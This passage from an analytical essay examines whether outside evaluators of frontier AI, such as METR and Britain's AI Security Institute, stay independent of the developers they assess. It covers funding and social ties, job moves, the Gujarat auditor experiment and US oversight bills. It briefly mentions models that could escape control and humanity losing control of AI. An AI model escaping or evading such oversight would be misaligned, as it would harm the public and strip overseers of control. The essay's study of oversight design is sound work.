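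Some METR staff also have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", according to a METR disclosure quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). METR added that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those companies' staff. These ties are older than the team at Anthropic, so a researcher who found the six embedded evaluators on friendly terms with Anthropic's staff in 2027 couldn't attribute this simply to the shared offices.

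A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint reports that the more than 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute came from universities, AI safety organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that many took a pay cut to join. The pay cuts suggest that money was not their main reason, although some may hope to return to industry on better terms. The columnist wants the government to give the institute more power, so had a reason to present its staff favourably.

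An evaluator that refused to hire anyone from industry would find it hard to recruit. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has said METR is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in testing the most advanced models among what evaluators need, and few people outside the developers have had the chance to acquire it.

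### Funders and family ties

Critics including David Sacks pointed to these connections in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted. Gyges went further and argued that METR had not been captured, because it was "never meaningfully independent." He pointed out that the accounting profession would normally consider an auditor to have a conflict of interest if the auditor had lived with or dated people at the audited firm.

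Gyges also traced METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work then called Open Philanthropy, supported the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. Gyges accepts that METR appears to have mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving. But METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. If the grant is part of the $71 million that METR raised in six months, it makes up about a seventh of that total.

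A harsher version of the story spread on social media, where a post claimed that wealth from Anthropic shares held by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds the foundations that support METR. The post drew nearly five million views, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed it without checking it. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving.

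Even if the critics have traced the money correctly, it passes through several organisations before it reaches METR, so the donors have no easy way to reward a lenient report. The connections are better evidence that the donors, the evaluators and some of the developers belong to the same circle than that anyone is buying favourable findings.

In response to the charge about money, METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This is stricter than its earlier policy. Barnes had said in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She also acknowledged that METR was not immune from conflicting incentives. But funding rules don't address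 the critics' point about friends, spouses and former colleagues.

Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluation should become an ordinary paid industry. It refuses fees that depend on its findings and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluation. Although Apollo's policy makes payment visible and METR's avoids it, both deal mainly with incentives.

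The overseers also have financial ties to one another. METR lists the British institute among its funders and has a small contract to give technical help to the EU's AI Office. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI, another non-profit that measures AI capabilities, more than $34 million since March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. When several evaluators reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence if they share staff, training and donors.

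In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped such links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the September open letter on embedded evaluators. He then applied a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of any conflicts. He suggests imagining that the companies were BP and Shell and that the evaluators were environmental non-profits funded by people with oil shares. The comparison is a fair test of public trust, but it doesn't measure influence, because the map doesn't show how many decisions, if any, a link has affected.

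### Loyalty to a company or alarm about AI?

Evaluators and developers may share a fear of what AI could do, rather than sympathy for the companies. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and it warns that humanity could lose control of these systems. Mint's columnist says the British institute's staff voice similar fears in private and that many want governments to intervene more. Some developers' founders say much the same in public. An evaluator who joined out of alarm might be harder on a developer than someone with no strong views, or might give extra trust to a company that claims to be alarmed too.

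To tell loyalty from alarm, researchers would need findings on which the two would bias an evaluator in different directions.

| What the evaluator finds | Likely bias from loyalty to the company | Likely bias from alarm about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The model is more dangerous than the company says | Play it down | Exaggerate it |
| The company has broken a safety commitment | Play it down | Stress it |
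| AI is less dangerous than the company warns | Play it down | Play it down |

The last row applies to a company such as Anthropic, which has publicly called for slower AI development. Evidence that AI is less dangerous than believed would weaken its case, so an evaluator loyal to the company and one alarmed about AI would both have a reason to play down that evidence.

METR's record on Anthropic doesn't look much like loyalty. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section of an Anthropic risk report on the risk of AI speeding up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and vague questions in a survey that Anthropic had relied on, and it thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

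In November, shortly before Anthropic's planned public share sale, METR reported on 11 weeks of the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. The result was alarming but not unwelcome. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of the conclusions matched his own, and Amodei had called for a slowdown while METR was still working. Some investors may even have liked hearing that Anthropic was speeding up.

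Some evidence suggests that METR's staff had not gone looking for this result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The published estimate was about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. People who abandon their own forecast after seeing the data are probably learning from it. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, so outsiders can't check that part.

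### Evaluators who may work for the company next

People also move from overseeing AI to working for its developers, or consider doing so. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister in 2023, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity. One of the evaluators on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

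Bak-Coleman describes this in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), drawing on METR's own disclosures. METR had answered "No" to a question about simultaneous employment on the checklist for AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The answer was accurate, because the checklist only covers staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time. By comparison, the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also found that Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR, worked on METR's 2026 risk report covering OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention his earlier job. He doesn't show that any finding changed as a result. METR did disclose the job talks, so readers could take them into account.

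Economists have two accounts of how a possible future job affects an overseer. In one, officials go easy on companies that might hire them, an unspoken deal that De Chiara and Schwarz modelled. In the other, officials are strict to show employers how good they are. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reviewed the evidence for both around 2017.

The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied more than 10,000 patent examiners and over a million applications from 2001 to 2015. About 1,000 of the examiners left to become patent practitioners. These examiners were 10% more likely to grant patents than their colleagues, and granted 10–16% more to the companies that later hired them.

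A company might have hired patent examiners who already liked its inventions. To check, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at companies near an examiner's old university. They assumed that examiners might want to live there, which would make these companies possible employers whether or not they ever hired the examiner. Examiners were 10% more likely to grant these companies patents, which suggests that they had future jobs in mind.

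But affection for a place could produce the same pattern. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen found that credit analysts gave higher ratings to municipal bonds from their home states. Analysts who had moved away were more generous than those who still lived there, so better local knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Kimberly Cornaggia thinks people remember a place fondly after leaving it. That fondness doesn't depend on hoping for a job there. A former Anthropic researcher might feel the same way about Anthropic, which would be cultural capture by a past employer rather than incentive capture by a future one.

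Other studies support the skill-based account. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private law firms had been more aggressive than their peers, judging by the settlements they obtained. DeHaan cautions that these lawyers may have chosen the easiest cases to win, and that the agency releases no data on who gets which case. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi followed the careers of more than 35,000 American bank regulators between 1988 and 2013. Those who moved to the private sector tended to be tougher on banks in the period before they left.

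A regulator's toughness before leaving for a bank isn't always good for the public. Seru suggests that banks may hire the most capable regulators partly to weaken the agencies. Officials may also have a motive to make the rules complicated, because those who understand them are then worth more to a bank. The AI equivalent would be tests so elaborate that companies needed former evaluators to help them pass.

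Elisabeth Kempf's study of credit analysts may explain why the results conflict. Analysts who left for investment banks were more accurate than their colleagues overall, but less accurate about the banks they later joined. An overseer can therefore impress the industry while favouring one firm. Kempf thinks the benefits of these moves probably outweigh the harms, since analysts rarely rated a future employer.

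AI evaluators would often be testing the models of a company they might later want to work for. A securities lawyer who is hard on one company can join any of many law firms, none of which was the target of the case. But the obvious private employers for an expert in testing advanced models are the few companies that build them. An evaluator may therefore want both to show skill in testing a company's models and to please that company as a future employer. How this affects the evaluator's work may depend on who is hiring, because the head of a company's safety team might want someone who finds serious faults, while an executive worried about a launch might not.

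### How a recruit can weaken a former employer

Hiring from industry may also make an overseer stronger. Hübert, Rezaee and Colner (2021), in *Going Into Government*, show how this can happen even if the recruit still shares the industry's views. In their model, a government and an interest group want different policies, but both want whatever policy they get to work well. Leaving aside the cost of developing policy, the government's payoff is

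bq − α(x̂ − x)²

where q is the policy's quality, b is the value of quality, x is the chosen policy, x̂ is the policy the government would prefer, and α is how much it minds the difference. A government without technical staff can't produce quality itself, so the group offers it a well-designed policy that leans towards the group's interests.

Suppose b and α are both 1 and the group offers quality worth 9. A government whose own attempt would be worth nothing accepts a policy up to 3 units from its preference, because 3² = 9. Then an insider leaves the group for the government and helps it write its own policy, worth 5. The group's offer now has to be worth at least 5 to the government, so the same quality gets the group a shift of only 2 units, because 9 − 2² = 5. The group could still get 3 units by raising its quality to 14, but the government would then get a better policy for the same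 concession.

In Hübert and colleagues' model, an insider who moves to government gets no extra pay and has no influence over the government's aims. The insider will still often choose to move if this adds enough to the government's abilities, because the insider also cares about quality. British institute staff who took pay cuts to leave AI companies may be real examples. They can design their own tests, so the institute has less need to accept a developer's methods in exchange for its help.

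The result depends on recruits not changing what their new employer wants. Hübert and colleagues do not say how often this is true. This assumption is more plausible for an official who answers to ministers than for a researcher at METR, a non-profit with a few dozen staff, whose technical employees help decide which dangers deserve attention. A recruit from Anthropic could make METR better at testing Anthropic's models and also more inclined to define risk as Anthropic does.

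### Separating selection from socialisation

The career histories show that selection is a serious possibility in AI evaluation, but they don't show what evaluators believed when they arrived. METR and the British institute could record those beliefs by giving every recruit the same questionnaire in the first week, each year after that, and again after they leave. It would need separate questions about how alarmed they are about AI and how much they trust particular companies. Applicants who turned down an offer would be a useful comparison group, since they were interested in the work but did not do it.

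METR alone is too small for such a study. Suppose the changes over a year in employees' trust in Anthropic, scored from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 10 points even without any contact. Comparing the six embedded evaluators with 24 colleagues could then reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more. At the British institute, comparing 50 people who work with a developer and 50 who don't could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points.

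Random assignment could also remove much of the selection problem. If METR or the institute had several people qualified to work with either Anthropic or OpenAI, it could assign them to the companies at random. The two groups should then start with much the same outlook, so if each group later trusted its own company more, selection could not explain the difference. To rule out learning as the explanation, the questionnaire should include questions about matters on which neither company had shown them any evidence.

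Researchers could also test evaluators' judgements by giving new recruits and experienced staff the same records of a model's behaviour, sometimes with the developer's name and sometimes without. If, in their first week, former Anthropic employees judged the records more kindly when they saw Anthropic's name, that would point to selection. If the name made no difference to recruits at first but began to sway them after a year of joint work, socialisation would be the likelier cause.

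Many people in this field published dated forecasts and opinions about AI risk before they joined an evaluator. Researchers could compare these with what the same people wrote later, using readers who didn't know who wrote each text or when. To study the revolving door between evaluators and AI companies, they would also need the dates of job offers and applications, including unsuccessful ones. Without those records, an evaluator who went easy on a company and was then turned down for a job there would look the same as one who never applied.

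## Which safeguards keep overseers informed and independent?

Until someone collects such records, designers of AI oversight have to borrow safeguards from fields with better data. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a certificate from the regulator, which could withdraw it for false reporting, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in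 a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed before the study that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken them all.

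The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
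4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants still under the old rules. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but by the colleges' readings only 41% did.

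| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, auditors' share minus colleges' share (all pollutants) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors understated pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

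About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the overall fall, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants, since capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

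The experiment tested the package as a whole, so it can't show what each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. Without assignment, auditors would still win business through a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor paid too little could not afford to take the measurements. The one clue about a single part is that reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the others, when pay for accuracy began, but the researchers had not randomised that change.

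The old system's three-year limit didn't keep auditors honest, probably because the plant chose the next auditor. Its degree requirement didn't either, so expertise alone is weak protection when the client can switch auditors.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

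### Could AI oversight copy the package?

Re-checks should carry over fairly well to AI oversight. A second team can run the same test on the same version of a model and compare results, much as the colleges took a second water sample. The team can't do this for a judgement, such as whether managers take warnings seriously.

Re-checks of AI evaluations would have to be much more frequent, though. At the 20% re-check rate in Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings had only about an 11% chance of escaping every re-check (0.8^10). An AI evaluator might write two reports a year on a developer, and at the same rate there would be a 64% chance that neither was re-checked. Re-checkers would have to cover nearly every report, or re-check randomly chosen tests within each one.

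Random assignment looks harder for AI, because only a handful of organisations can test advanced models, while 42 audit firms worked on these plants in the first year. After excluding those with commercial ties to the developer, a regulator might have only two left to draw from. But even a choice between two would remove much of the incentive to be lenient, as long as the developer didn't choose, because a lenient evaluator would be no more likely to get the next job.

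Assignment also sacrifices some expertise, because an evaluator new to a company has to learn its tools, records and staff. A new draw every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. For AI, a draw every three years might be a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested this.

A common funding pool counters incentive capture by breaking the link between a particular report and a particular payment. Anthropic already says that evaluation funding should eventually come from government or a pool. A complete pool would have to pay for evaluators' access to models as well as their time, since METR gets free tokens from the developers it reviews. It would also have to pay enough to cover the work, because audits can suffer when fees are too low, as they did in Gujarat.

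Someone also has to run the pool. In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal released a plan for federal charters for AI companies, with charter fees funding the authority that oversees them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the plan as a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. The Office of Thrift Supervision, IndyMac's regulator, was also partly funded by fees and seems to have courted banks with light regulation. A single authority that no company could leave would have less reason to compete for companies this way, but it would still lose income if a large company failed or moved abroad.

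AI oversight most lacks the power to punish that Gujarat's pollution regulator had. There, more truthful audits led plants to clean up because the worst polluters risked losing their electricity. A truthful report on an AI model may embarrass its developer, but under the voluntary agreements the developer can still release the model.

### Rotation, mixed teams and separate judges

Gujarat's reforms mainly changed financial incentives. They would do less about an evaluator who has come to think of a company's staff as "we", or who has stopped noticing faults. Rotating evaluators addresses both problems, and returning inspectors tend to report less. However, rotation discards knowledge, and AI has few evaluators to spare. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers capable of evaluating the most advanced systems work for the companies that build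 them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Frequent rotation would therefore mean accepting less skilled newcomers or recruiting more evaluators from developers, which would weaken independence in another way.

Staggering staff changes reduces the loss of knowledge. If all six members of an embedded team serve the same three-year term, the company faces six newcomers at once when it ends. If two leave every year instead, four members always have at least a year's experience. But those four may also teach the newcomers to defer to the company, as colleagues at the New York Fed apparently taught new examiners within three weeks. An agency should stagger the changes if it is mostly worried about losing knowledge, but replace everyone if it suspects the whole team has become too deferential.

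Mixed teams put people with different employers or nationalities on one job, so members have less of a shared group identity and a corrupt deal needs more people to agree to it. The evidence is encouraging but indirect. Europe's joint supervisory teams were associated with stricter results when fewer members came from the bank's home country, and adding a third inspector on Gulf of Mexico platforms seems to have led to more shutdown orders. A natural equivalent in AI would be a team of METR staff and British and American officials. Such a team would need more of the scarce experts, and the developer would have to trust more people with its secrets.

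A third option is to separate the people who test a model from those who decide what to do about the results. The testers can then work closely with the company while the decision-makers keep their distance. Distant decision-makers have a mixed record. The European Central Bank was stricter with large banks but less well informed, and FAA managers gave in to Boeing where their specialists had held out. Separation could work better if decision-makers received the testers' findings unedited and had to give written reasons for overruling the testers.

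### Jobs after evaluation

Cooling-off periods make an overseer wait before taking a job in the industry, which should weaken the pull of a future employer. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they examined. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 instead restricts the audit firm. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or finance chief, their old firm can't audit that company for a year, which gives the firm a reason to care where its staff go next.

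Making evaluators wait a year before joining an AI company doesn't change the incentive much. Suppose an evaluator expects to spend ten years there, earning $300,000 a year more than they do now. The job is worth an extra $3 million, and waiting a year reduces this to $2.7 million. A five-year ban would halve it, but it would also deter many of the people evaluation organizations most need to hire, since few employers besides AI companies want their skills, and METR already struggles to find researchers.

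It is also unclear whether a ban would make evaluators stricter, because the prospect of an industry job seems to have made some overseers in other fields more lenient and others tougher.

For AI, a narrower rule would lose less expertise. An evaluator could join any developer except the one they had just assessed, and would have to leave an assessment as soon as they began discussing a job with the developer being assessed. When one of METR's evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic, readers of METR's disclosure could not tell whether the talks had affected the work. Moving that person to another project would have left the assessment one researcher short for a few weeks.

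### Publishing, outside seats and training

A right to publish gives evaluators an incentive to be candid, because they can earn a reputation for it, and lets outsiders act on findings that a regulator ignores. METR has this right at Anthropic, subject to narrow redactions, but the New York Fed's team at Goldman did not. However, a published report might expose trade secrets or help an attacker, and employees may say less to someone who can quote them. No experiment has tested whether a right to publish makes evaluators stricter.

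Giving public interest groups a seat in oversight, as tripartism does, guards against a quiet deal between overseer and company. Jayapal's framework would similarly put a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist on each AI company's board. These directors could press managers over a safety problem, but they couldn't easily tell the public that an evaluator had missed it, because directors owe duties to the company and normally keep its secrets.

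Training that builds professional identity is the least expensive of these safeguards and the only one that directly targets evaluators' identification with developers. However, the supporting studies of Dutch supervisors and ship inspectors measured an identity people already had, so training may not have the same effect. Training would do more good if it taught evaluators to record doubts, disagree in writing and report pressure, because others can check whether they do these things.

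### Evaluators in the American proposals

The American accord that six companies are now putting into practice leaves evaluation voluntary. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Purser's institute wants to require audits of all developers of the most advanced AI. A developer can currently end the arrangement, and none of the safeguards above can solve that problem. A legal requirement would address it but would leave open who does the evaluating.

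Three members of the House of Representatives released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block dangerous ones. Resident bank and nuclear examiners work under a similar arrangement, so the evaluators would need similar protections, such as time at other sites and limits on how long they stay at one company.

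The draft's great advantage is that no developer could pick, pay or dismiss these evaluators, but a president could. The White House and Congress have already pushed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut its inspections, and in September the administration temporarily stopped American companies from giving Britain's institute new models. Evaluators who answer to the commerce secretary would have little protection if the secretary wanted a national champion to launch on time. Recruitment would also be difficult because the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would allow some time for hiring but is a long wait given how quickly models improve.

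Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but it relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers against public goals, instead of government testers. Their independence would depend heavily on whether the developer or the government chose them. In September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, would also place outside evaluators inside companies, with "employee-like access", and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

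Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary critical of the bill, describes how it would work. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years would have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety framework would be good enough if followed as written. The bill also sets conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent.

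Trahan has since reworked the bill, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A verifier under such a law can find a company's own plan inadequate but has no fixed standard to judge it against, which gives a sympathetic verifier more room to be generous.

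CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that Anthropic had promoted its own draft bill, which would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The government could act only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped control posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

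Under the payment rule, a flat fee doesn't depend on this year's findings, but next year's contract might. This more ordinary form of influence could tempt overseers to soften their findings, and the auditors in Gujarat faced the same temptation. The 72-hour duty is a stronger safeguard because the developer couldn't veto it, but it would not cover a finding that a company had broken a promise or that a safeguard worked badly in less extreme cases.

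### State verifiers and the insurance alternative

Several states are trying private verification without waiting for Congress. Tam's *United States*, a guide for companies, notes that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Virginia is studying the model. A California bill that offered certified developers protection from lawsuits failed this year.

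Supporters of private verification, such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than agencies do and that competition will keep their standards up to date. But competition would also give verifiers a reason to please developers. AI Frontiers objects that under these schemes developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

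This problem is worse when verifiers have few customers. A Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a team with a full load would lose about 7% of its work if one plant left. If six large AI developers were split equally among three verifiers, each verifier would have two clients and would lose half its business if one left. However, Duflo and colleagues note that a few large auditors may protect their reputations better than many small ones. They add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator watching.

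| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who can replace it | Who can keep findings quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from donations | Anthropic, by ending the arrangement | Anthropic, in narrow categories |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Presumably government | Government | Probably government officials |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer, or Commerce through the licence | Not the developer alone, because verifiers report to federal officials |
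| Anthropic's draft bill | Presumably the developer | Developer, at a fee unrelated to the result | Presumably the developer | Nobody, for the most serious risks |
| Connecticut's pilot | Developer, from up to five approved bodies | Developer | Developer, or the state | Probably the developer, which need not use an unfavourable verdict |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer | Probably insurer and developer together |

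The FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot could fix much of the problem by having the government assign each developer a verifier from its licensed list and having the developer pay a set fee into a pool. Verifiers would keep their technical freedom, and a harsh one would be as likely as a lenient one to get the next assignment. This wouldn't help if too few bodies qualified. Amuse on X worries about such a shortage, comparing it to a bridge inspection system with three approved firms and a nine-month wait for each. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report would at least show whether a shortage was developing.

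AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger pays for the damage, so it has a reason to find out how risky a model is. It could raise the premium for a risky model or refuse to cover it. The evaluator would then work for the party that loses money if the report is wrong. The factory audits give this idea some support, since auditors recorded more violations when the brand paid them than when the supplier did.

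Insurance works less well for the disasters that worry AI researchers most, because policies have limits. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion. The smaller accident costs the insurer an average of $10 million a year, and the larger one only $1 million. For the public, the larger disaster costs an average of $100 million a year, ten times as much as the smaller. An insurer would therefore pay its evaluators to look mostly for the smaller accident. It would also have few past claims to learn from, and it might underprice the risk to win one of a handful of very large customers.
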